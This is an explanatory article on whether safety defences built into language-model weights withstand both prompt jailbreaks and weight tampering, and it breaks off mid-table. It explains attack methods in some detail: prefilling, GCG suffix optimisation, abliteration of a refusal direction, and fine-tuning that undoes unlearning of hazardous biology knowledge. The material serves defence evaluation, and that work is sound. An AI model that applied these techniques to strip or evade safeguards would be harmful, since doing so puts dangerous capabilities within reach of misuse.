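# Whether safety defences built into a model's weights protect against both white-box and black-box attacks

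## What do white-box and black-box attackers do, and what is a defence in the weights?

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Developers who want a model to withhold dangerous help can put filters around it. They can also use a weight-level defence, which changes the weights so that the model itself refuses, lacks the relevant knowledge or resists later modification. These defences matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download those models and run them without the developer's filters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while a white-box attacker has the weights and can read, edit or retrain them.

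*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the running example of a user who asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. The model converts the words into lists of numbers, and each layer transforms those numbers using the weights. The intermediate results are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in a model with safety training, the most likely tokens begin a refusal.

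A gradient measures how much a quantity would change if each of the numbers it depends on changed slightly. In training, the quantity is the model's error on an example, and the numbers are the model's weights. The developer computes the gradient, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, usually with far fewer examples. Developers commonly use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone else who has the weights can use it to teach the model to comply.

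### The ladder of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes which techniques each level of access allows. Black-box access allows only queries. White-box access also allows fine-tuning and gives access to the model's weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, which expose partial information such as the probabilities of the next token. The paper is about auditors, but the same levels of access apply to attackers.

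Attackers with the least access can only send prompts. An ordinary chatbot user controls the text of their own message, and the company writes everything around it. The user can reword a request for bomb instructions, present it as fiction, translate it, have a second model rewrite it after each refusal, or ask again. A prompt that gets the model to comply is called a jailbreak.

An attacker with more access also controls the system prompt or the opening of the answer. A system prompt is background text that gives the model a goal or a role, and customers who reach a model through a programming interface write their own. Some interfaces also let the customer write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues; this is called prefilling. For the bomb request, the attacker might supply the opening "Sure, here are some ideas". Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Open-Weight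 LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that this works because refusals typically appear in the first tokens of a response, which the prefill has already replaced. Some companies now block prefilling. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a prefill sent to Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error, as it did on Claude Fable 5. Prefilling is still possible on self-hosted models and at several hosting companies, according to *Sockpuppetting* (2026).

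A fine-tuning service lets an attacker influence a model's weights without possessing them. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model and runs it for the customer. An attacker would upload examples of compliance and then ask about the bomb in plain words. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which as few as ten examples jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Companies can screen the uploads, though attackers can craft data that passes the screen. OpenAI is also phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027.

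With the weights in hand, the attacker can compute gradients and use them to search for a prompt. The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced. It leaves the bomb request as it is and appends a string of tokens, then adjusts that string to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{target} \mid x)$$

where *x* is the whole prompt and the target is a compliant opening that repeats the request. The gradient picks out promising token swaps, the algorithm tries a batch of them, keeps the best, and starts again. What comes out is text, usually gibberish, that anyone can paste into a chat window. It need not even go to the model that produced it. Zou and colleagues optimised their strings on small open models and sent them to commercial chatbots, where success reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. Those are models of 2023, so the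 numbers are history, but the route from one person's gradients to another person's prompt still exists.

A white-box attacker can also edit the model's activations instead of searching for words. An embedding or latent attack adds optimised numbers to the vectors that represent the prompt, or to activations deeper in the model, and these additions need not correspond to any text. In abliteration, a cruder method, the attacker compares the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, treats the difference as a direction associated with refusal, and removes it. The wording of the bomb request stays the same, but the model has lost much of the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal. The attacker can do this while the model runs, or build the removal permanently into the weights, as Kuo and colleagues did.

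At the highest level of access, the attacker retrains the weights. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress refusals. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*, a test suite for such attacks, that even training on harmless data can destabilise a safeguard, so some people who weaken a model this way do not intend to attack it.

Someone with a full copy of the weights has every level of access. Someone with one of the middle levels may not have all the levels below it, since a company could sell fine-tuning and still reject prefills.

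### Two meanings of "white-box"

The literature uses "white-box attack" for two different activities. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) applies the term to attackers who use the weights to optimise a prompt, and *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) gives GCG as the representative case. In *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* (2026), the white-box attack edits the model itself. Surveys often combine these activities under one label. *SoK* (2025) includes both prompt optimisation and malicious fine-tuning, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) lists gradients, changes to parameters and changes to activations.

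"White-box" is fine as an umbrella term, but it misleads when a developer runs GCG against a defence, finds that it holds, and reports robustness to white-box attacks, because GCG attacks the model only through its input text. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) put the same 520 harmful requests to two of Meta's open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once with GCG and once with the refusal direction removed. By human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% and 5.0% of requests. When automated judges did the scoring, removing the refusal direction had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the model and the judge. The gap varies, since GCG does much better on other models and in other settings, but a reader who saw only these GCG figures would have badly misjudged how safe the two models were once an attacker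 had their weights.

From here on, *white-box prompt search* means using gradients to find a prompt, and *tampering* means changing the weights or activations. "White-box" alone covers both. Che and colleagues similarly distinguish tampering from what they call input-space attacks, which include both GCG and handwritten prompts.

### What weight-level defences try to do

In the oldest approach, the developer teaches the model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with safe replies, or on human preferences between replies. The model may still contain harmful knowledge, such as how to build a bomb. Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds an adversary that disturbs the model's activations during training, so that the model learns to behave safely despite the disturbance.

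Other defences disrupt the processing that produces harmful answers. Circuit breaking, or representation rerouting (RR), pushes the activations behind a harmful answer away from their usual direction, so an answer about bombs breaks down even if the model has started giving it.

Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge after the model has acquired it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that jailbreaking the model afterwards would gain an attacker little, because the knowledge would no longer be there to extract.

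A fourth family of defences is meant to resist fine-tuning attacks. For instance, the developer can simulate the attack during training and adjust the weights until the model still refuses harmful requests after it, or train the model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general ability.

Pretraining data filtering starts earliest, before training begins. The developer removes documents on the dangerous subject so that the model doesn't learn the material, although someone could later teach it the material by fine-tuning.

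Hossain and colleagues distinguish refusal-based safeguards from ignorance-based ones. The difference matters when someone edits the model, because a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still know how, while an ignorant model does not. A method can belong to both families. Che and colleagues, for example, test representation rerouting both as a way to unlearn biology and as a protection against jailbreaks.

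None of these defences is a filter. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and can redirect some requests to another model. Such a check may stop the bomb request very well, but it is separate software that an attacker running a downloaded model can leave out. In tests of commercial chatbots, a refusal may come from the weights or from a filter, and the person typing often cannot tell which.

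### How researchers measure success and cost

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test suite, defines it for a given behaviour as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i)\big)$$

where the *x*ᵢ are the *N* test prompts, *f* is the model, and *c* is a judge that returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise.

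Results depend heavily on *c*. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and gave them to three open models. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successes, while a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. In many of the supposed successes on one model, it had only translated the request back into English. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that jailbreaks that overcome a model's unwillingness also tend to lower its competence, so a compliant answer about the bomb may be useless.

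The number of attempts also matters. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1%, ninety tries bring it to about 60%. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each without any jailbreak, their stricter judge counted half of the requests as successful attacks. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that security calls for worst-case thinking. An attacker who finds a flaw that users would hit by accident once in a million times can hit it every time. For a defence that faces several attacks, the strongest attack's ASR is therefore more informative than the average.

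Researchers often measure a model's hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Its questions have four choices, so guessing scores 25%. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, so researchers can publish them without releasing the dangerous material. For the bomb request, the equivalent would be a quiz on the underlying chemistry. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. For an unlearned model, the score after an attack matters at least as much as the score before, because it can reveal knowledge that unlearning only hid.

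Neither measure is informative unless we also know how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, and a model that produces nonsense scores at chance on WMDP-Bio. Kuo and colleagues therefore measure the quality of answers to harmless requests and how often the model wrongly refuses them. Che and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in an "unlearning score", which is the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the drop in general ability, divided by the gap between the original accuracy and chance. Ideal unlearning scores 1 and the original model scores 0. For example, two of their methods, Gradient Difference and representation rerouting, lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy almost equally, from 70% to 25% and 26% respectively. But on MT-Bench, a test of longer written answers, the Gradient Difference model fell from 0.78 to 0.13, while the rerouted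 model kept 0.76. The unlearning score was 0.17 for Gradient Difference and 0.96 for representation rerouting.

The same caution applies to attacks. Hossain and colleagues count a tampered model only if its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning has dropped by no more than 10%, because a model that agrees to explain how to build a bomb but can no longer write a coherent explanation poses little threat.

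### What "generalises" can mean

The strongest claim is equal protection, meaning that the defence works about as well against tampering as against prompts. Suppose an undefended model answers the bomb request and similar requests 80% of the time under either kind of attack. A defence that protects equally would lower both rates to, say, 5%.

A weaker claim is that the defence gives some protection against an attack its developer did not train against. A defence trained only against jailbreaks would meet this claim if it cut their success rate to 5% and abliteration's to 60%. The remaining risk from abliteration would still worry anyone about to release the weights.

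The third claim is about prediction, and it can be true even of defences that protect nobody. If the models most vulnerable to tampering are also the most vulnerable to prompts, an evaluator can test for one weakness to learn about the other. Che and colleagues distinguish this correlation from a conservative estimate, where tampering succeeds at least as often as the best prompt attack. An attack can provide either one without the other. For example, fine-tuning that broke every model completely would never understate the danger from prompts, but it wouldn't show which model was safest to offer through a chat interface.

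## Is there reason to expect one defence to stop both?

There is, but the purely logical argument runs in one direction only, from the weights to the prompts. Someone who holds the weights can also send prompts. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, accordingly describe the black-box threat model as "a strict subset" of the white-box one. Write *B* for the set of attacks that need only prompts and *W* for the set of attacks possible with the weights. Since *W* contains all of *B*, for any model *M*

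$$\max_{a \in B} \text{ASR}(a, M) \;\le\; \max_{a \in W} \text{ASR}(a, M)$$

The left side is the success rate of the best possible prompt attack, and the right side is the success rate of the best possible attack of any kind. The right side cannot be lower, because prompt attacks are among the attacks it covers.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer tests a model against four attacks, adds a defence against fine-tuning, and tests again.

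| Attack (invented success rates) | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rewording | 10% | 10% |
| Persistent jailbreaking | 30% | 30% |
| Abliteration | 20% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning | 70% | 5% |
| Best attack with prompts only | 30% | 30% |
| Best attack with the weights | 70% | 30% |

Before the defence, having the weights raises an attacker's success rate by 40 percentage points. Afterwards, the weights give no advantage, because the attacker's best option is now the jailbreak. A developer who reported the 5% as the success rate of white-box attacks would understate it by 25 points. A defence that resists one attack using the weights, even the strongest, may not help against prompts.

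If the developer could hold every attack in *W* to 5%, safety against prompts would follow, since prompts are among those attacks. Nobody can check this by trying every attack. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, and retraining gives an attacker even more options. With unlimited data and computing power, someone with the weights could train the model into a different one. A claim of white-box robustness therefore needs a limit on the attacker's budget. The inequality still holds if both attackers have the same limit.

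Suppose an evaluator tests only abliteration, which needs the weights, and persistent jailbreaking, which doesn't, and reports success rates of 20% with the weights and 30% without them. An attacker with the weights could also use the jailbreak, so the true white-box rate is at least 30%. The 20% result shows that abliteration is a poor attack on this model, not that having the weights makes an attack harder.

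### Gradient masking

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this last situation years before chatbot jailbreaks existed. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly. In adversarial training, the usual defence, developers generate such pictures during training and teach the model the correct labels. To save computation, some developers used a single-step attack, which computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction the gradient indicates.

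Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested an adversarially trained classifier that mislabelled 22.0% of ordinary images. A single-step white-box attack raised its error rate only to 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for the same type of classifier without the defence. The researchers then computed pixel changes on other classifiers and applied them to the defended one, which is a black-box attack because it uses nothing from inside the target. The strongest version raised the error rate to 40.8%.

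The training could reduce the error on attacked images in two ways. It could make the classifier robust, or it could make the error vary so sharply around each image that the gradient there no longer pointed towards damaging changes. The second happened, and it is called gradient masking. The damaging changes still existed, and an attacker could find them by using another model's gradients. When Tramèr and colleagues moved each image by a small random step before computing the gradient, the white-box attack produced an error rate of 64.8%, which made it stronger than the black-box attack again, as the inequality requires.

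Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences claiming white-box robustness at a leading 2018 conference relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Some defences cleaned up the image with an operation that has no useful gradient. The researchers ran that operation normally, but replaced it with a simple approximation when they computed the gradient. Their paper also lists warning signs of masked gradients, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients.

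With language models, it is even easier to mistake the failure of a weak white-box attack for a strong defence. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but has to change a prompt by whole tokens, and a small change in wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call current gradient-based prompt attacks "still unreliable", so a model may withstand GCG only because the attack searched poorly.

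An attack on the weights can also look weak because the evaluator doesn't let the attacker use all the access that comes with them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removed the refusal direction from the weights of Meta's Llama-2 13B chat model. The edited model complied with 6.9% of harmful requests, while a black-box attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request reached 15.0% on the unedited model. Both tests used Llama-2's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Anyone running their own copy can delete that prompt, and without it the edited model complied with 61.0%. The 61.0% and 15.0% figures don't fairly compare the two methods, because only the 15.0% was measured with the system prompt in place.

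### The refusal direction

The inequality does not show whether a model trained only against jailbreaks would also withstand tampering. That protection would carry over only if prompts and tampering exploited the same weakness, so that repairing it hindered both. Some evidence from inside the models suggests that they do.

Arditi and colleagues looked for such a weakness in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they made the comparison of average activations on which abliteration relies, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They repeated it at different layers and token positions and kept the difference that controlled refusal best. With that difference scaled to length 1 and written as $\hat{r}$, removing it from an activation *x* means computing

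$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how much of *x* lies along the direction, and the subtraction removes that part. After the subtraction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests, and one response said that describing the benefits of yoga could be dangerous.

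This directly explains abliteration, which makes the removal permanent by applying the same subtraction to every weight matrix that writes into the model's running activations, $W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}W$. The attacker needs no examples of harmful answers, and editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. The edit barely changes general ability. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 79.9% to 79.8%.

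The same direction may also account for suffix attacks such as GCG. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused and ran each one unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strongly active with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the instruction, and the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to itself. The prompt and the weight edit therefore suppressed the same internal signal in different ways. However, this test used one suffix on one very small model, and the evidence for prompt attacks is much weaker than for the weight edit.

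Later work still uses the refusal direction but no longer assumes there is only one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then adds and removes it as a check before the main experiments. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core with additions specific to each category. Several components of refusal remain after ablation. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of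 directions can control refusal.

The argument for a shared weakness still holds despite these findings, because it requires a common core rather than a single direction. But a defence that protects only one direction may leave others open to attack through a prompt or an edit.

### Shallow alignment

Another candidate for the shared weakness lies in the model's output. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. For a request *x* and a harmful answer *h*, the probability of the whole answer is

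$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where *h*₁ is the first token and *h*₍>1₎ is everything after it. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second factor can stay as high as it was, and if something else supplies the opening, the rest of the harmful answer follows.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the same model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, almost as low as the safety-trained model's.

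This explains why prompt attacks such as prefilling and GCG, which both aim for a compliant opening, work. It also explains why fine-tuning attacks, which change the weights, work so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were much larger for the first tokens than for later ones, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps.

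The paper also tests the shallowness explanation by training the model to recover from a harmful start. Many of the 256 artificial training examples begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. If all these attacks exploit shallowness, this training should weaken all of them.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before recovery training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
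| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, a second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Prefilling almost stopped working, although GCG kept a substantial part of its success. The model also retained more of its safety after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its safety, although the attack succeeded less often than before in several, but not all, cases. The defence targeted the supposed common cause, but its protection against prompt attacks carried over only modestly to attacks on the weights.

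Qi and colleagues made fine-tuning much safer by changing its objective to penalise large shifts in the first five tokens. After training on the same 100 harmful examples, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time, against 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. This result supports their diagnosis, and a company could use the new objective in a fine-tuning service. But it doesn't stop someone who has downloaded the model, because they can use the ordinary objective instead.

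Recent papers confirm that defences resist prefilling better when they act deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard training on preferred and rejected answers, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better.

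The method in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then examines the activations there. The further a harmful answer has progressed, the more clearly these activations distinguish it from a harmless one. So the effect of safety training on the output is shallow, but information that the answer is harmful is still available well into it.

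### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

A third account concerns abilities rather than refusals, and also covers unlearning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose that fine-tuning rarely deletes what a model learned in pretraining. It usually adds a thin layer of processing, which they call a wrapper, and leaves the old ability in place underneath.

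One study used small models whose abilities were known exactly. One model learned to count how often certain letters occur in a string, and further training then taught it to count only the letter b. In some versions of the training data, the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's, so the model could take a shortcut by counting a's and adding one. When the further training used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original ability to count a's.

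The researchers also ran a test closer to ordinary language, in which models learned to write simple children's stories and were then trained to avoid plot twists. In one version, 12% of the stories still contained a twist after this training, the same share as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Both models were then trained to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model put a twist in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. The first model improved faster because it was recovering an ability it had learned in pretraining, which the control had to learn from scratch.

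The wrapper account fits attacks that prune the weights or fine-tune briefly. It also explains why fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a defence, since a wrapper may be easy to disturb by accident. On this account, a jailbreak prompt reaches the old ability because the wrapper doesn't act on that input. Jain and colleagues cite successful jailbreaks as support for this, but they didn't test it, and their models are far simpler than a chatbot. The wrapper was also less thin when they combined a higher learning rate with data that offered no shortcut, which changed the model's underlying computation more.

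Later evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. Che and colleagues could undo leading unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model within 16 steps of fine-tuning, which suggests the methods had not removed the knowledge. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data. The model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had moved markedly towards compliance.

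If the wrapper account is right, there is more reason to expect one defence to fail against both attacks than to stop both. A developer who only strengthens the wrapper may block many prompts, but anyone who can retrain the model can still recover the ability. Only removing the ability itself would address the weakness that both attacks exploit.

### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Even attacks of the same kind do not always work in the same way, which makes this evidence less encouraging. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared two fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each using only ten examples. The first used harmful requests with compliant answers, and the second taught the model a new identity as an obedient assistant. Both raised the average harmfulness of answers from close to 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

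The two attacks had quite different effects inside the model. In the original model, the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ from about layer 14 onwards. The attack with harmful examples sharply weakened this difference beyond layer 19. The identity attack left it almost unchanged, but the model still complied with harmful requests. A defence that preserved the difference in the upper layers might therefore stop the first attack but not the second, even though both are fine-tuning attacks that use the same access.

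Leong and colleagues also started the attacked models' answers with a refusal. If the attacks had affected only the opening tokens, this should have restored safe answers, as it did for the untrained base model in Qi and colleagues' experiment. It helped much less here: even with refusal openings of up to 50 tokens, the attacked models still produced unsafe answers about half as often as with no supplied opening. The two experiments used different requests and judges, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that fine-tuning attacks change more than how an answer begins. This may partly explain why recovery training helped so much more against prefilling than against harmful fine-tuning. Leong and colleagues studied only one model, so the same layers may not matter in others.

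Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate processes. *Minionese* reports a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *DataShield* reports that the directions for harmfulness and compliance are nearly at right angles in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a change along one barely affects the other. This separation might also reconcile Arditi and colleagues' finding that an adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction with a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that such suffixes hardly alter the representation of harmfulness.

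Because recognising harm and refusing are separate processes, a defence can strengthen one and leave the other exposed. Training a model to recognise harm despite fictional framings or translations should help against prompts that disguise a request. It would do little against abliteration, which removes the refusal that recognition would normally trigger. A defence that makes refusal itself harder to suppress has a better chance of working against both, at least where the prompt and the edit act on the same signal. Some overlap probably exists, since Che and colleagues found that the success of several tampering attacks correlates with that of prompt attacks. But the mechanisms differ enough that a developer can't assume a defence against one attack will stop another without testing both.

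## What happens when the same models face both kinds of attack?

Che and colleagues used eleven attacks on 65 models trained to unlearn hazardous biology and on nine chat models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Five of the attacks change only the prompt, and six tamper with the model's weights or activations. The prompt attacks recovered little of the unlearned biology, while tampering recovered most of it from every model that could still write fluently. The researchers also examined whether evaluators can use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has tried yet. If so, tampering would be useful even to a company that never releases its weights.

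### The models and the attacks

All the models are versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to it, each with 1,600 passages from biology papers that the model should forget and up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text to preserve its other abilities. They saved a copy at eight evenly spaced points in each training run, which gave 64 models, and added one that the developers of Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) had already released.

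The eight methods differ in what they do to the hazardous material:

- Gradient Difference raises the model's error on the biology passages while keeping its error on other text low.
- Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the activations that hazardous text produces. A variant adds latent adversarial training.
- Representation Noising (RepNoise) pushes those activations towards random noise.
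- Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to respond as if it had never learned the subject.
- Representation rerouting (RR) is circuit breaking applied to biology.
- TAR rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training.
- PullBack & proJect (PB&J) looks for changes to the activations that hurt performance on the biology as much as possible and on everything else as little as possible.

Only two of the five prompt attacks could be carried out through an ordinary chat window. One is an adapted version of PAIR, in which a second language model writes a suffix and tries to improve it based on how accurately the target model answers. The other is a handwritten preface that presents the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key. Of the remaining three, GCG and a similar method called AutoPrompt search for prompts using white-box access. BEAST needs no gradients, but it chooses tokens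 using the probabilities the model assigns to them.

The tampering attacks include an embedding attack, a latent attack on the activations at layer 5, and a pruning attack that deletes the 15% of weights that matter least by a standard measure. The other three are fine-tuning attacks. The first updates every weight, and the second uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both train on a mix of hazardous and harmless biology papers. The third uses LoRA to train on Wikipedia text, as a harmless user might. The tampering attacks do not include abliteration.

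Each attack had to work on all questions at once. WMDP-Bio is multiple-choice, so a suffix tuned to one question could raise the score just by pushing the model towards the correct letter, and this would look like recovered knowledge.

### How much knowledge came back

Che and colleagues used their unlearning score to compare the methods before any attack. With *W* for accuracy on WMDP-Bio, *U* for general usefulness and the subscript 0 for the original model, it is

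$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

Usefulness is a weighted average. MT-Bench counts for half because it is the only test of the three that measures fluency. MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice, count for a quarter each. For the original model this gives ¼(0.64) + ¼(0.41) + ½(0.78) = 0.65, and for RMU it gives ¼(0.59) + ¼(0.42) + ½(0.68) = 0.59. RMU also lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, so

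$$S_{\text{RMU}} = \frac{0.44 - 0.06}{0.45} = 0.84$$

The table shows the copy with the highest unlearning score from each method. Each attack column gives the highest WMDP-Bio accuracy that any attack of that kind achieved.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
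| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

For every unlearning method except Gradient Difference and TAR, which ruined the model's writing, prompts raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points and tampering raised it by 31 to 47. RR, the method with the best unlearning score, removed 44 points of accuracy. The best prompt restored 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack restored 40. A developer who tested RR only with prompts would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

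Even the small gains from prompts may overstate what the prompts recovered. The best prompt attack raised the score of the original model, which had unlearned nothing, by 5 points. Some prompts evidently help a model do better on the test, and most of the gains in the prompt column are 5 points or less. Tampering raised the original model's score by only 1 point, so a similar effect can't explain the gains of 31 points or more from tampering.

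TAR is the only method that held up against tampering, but it damaged the model too much to be practical. It cut WMDP-Bio accuracy by 42 points but also cut usefulness by 38, which is why its score is only 0.09. Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss in a TAR model that its developers had released to resist harmful requests. That model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Damage alone doesn't explain TAR's resistance, though, because Gradient Difference harmed the model's fluency just as badly and tampering still brought its biology score back to 67%.

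The best defence also depends on the kind of attack. Among the six methods that kept the model fluent, RR did best against prompts but second worst against tampering. RMU did best against tampering but came fourth against prompts. On these results, a company would choose RR for a chat service and RMU for a model it planned to release openly.

Recovery was also fast. A single training step on 64 passages raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The passages came from the non-hazardous biology papers, so the models are very unlikely to have learned the answers from them. They must still have had most of the knowledge, which is consistent with the wrapper account of fine-tuning.

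The paper is inconsistent about how much training the other attacks needed. According to its main text, every fine-tuning attack took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but the appendix lists four attacks on the unlearned models that used 400 examples, three with 50 steps and one with 25. The 25 may be a slip, since going through 400 examples twice in batches of 16 takes 50 steps. This doesn't affect the one-step result. But some of the highest accuracies in the tampering column may come from the longer runs, so "within 16 steps" is a safer description of when the defences start to fail than of when they fail completely. Fifty steps is still very little compared with the 5,120 or more passes through the model that GCG needed, though passes in the two attacks aren't the same size.

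### A bound is not a correlation

Every defence in the table was much weaker against tampering than against prompt attacks. An evaluator might still be able to use tampering results to estimate the effect of prompt attacks, either because the two are correlated or because tampering gives a conservative bound. The example below shows the difference between a correlation and a bound, using invented numbers for how many points each attack adds to a model's score.

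| Attack (invented gains) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt attack | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Pruning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 40 | 35 | 38 |

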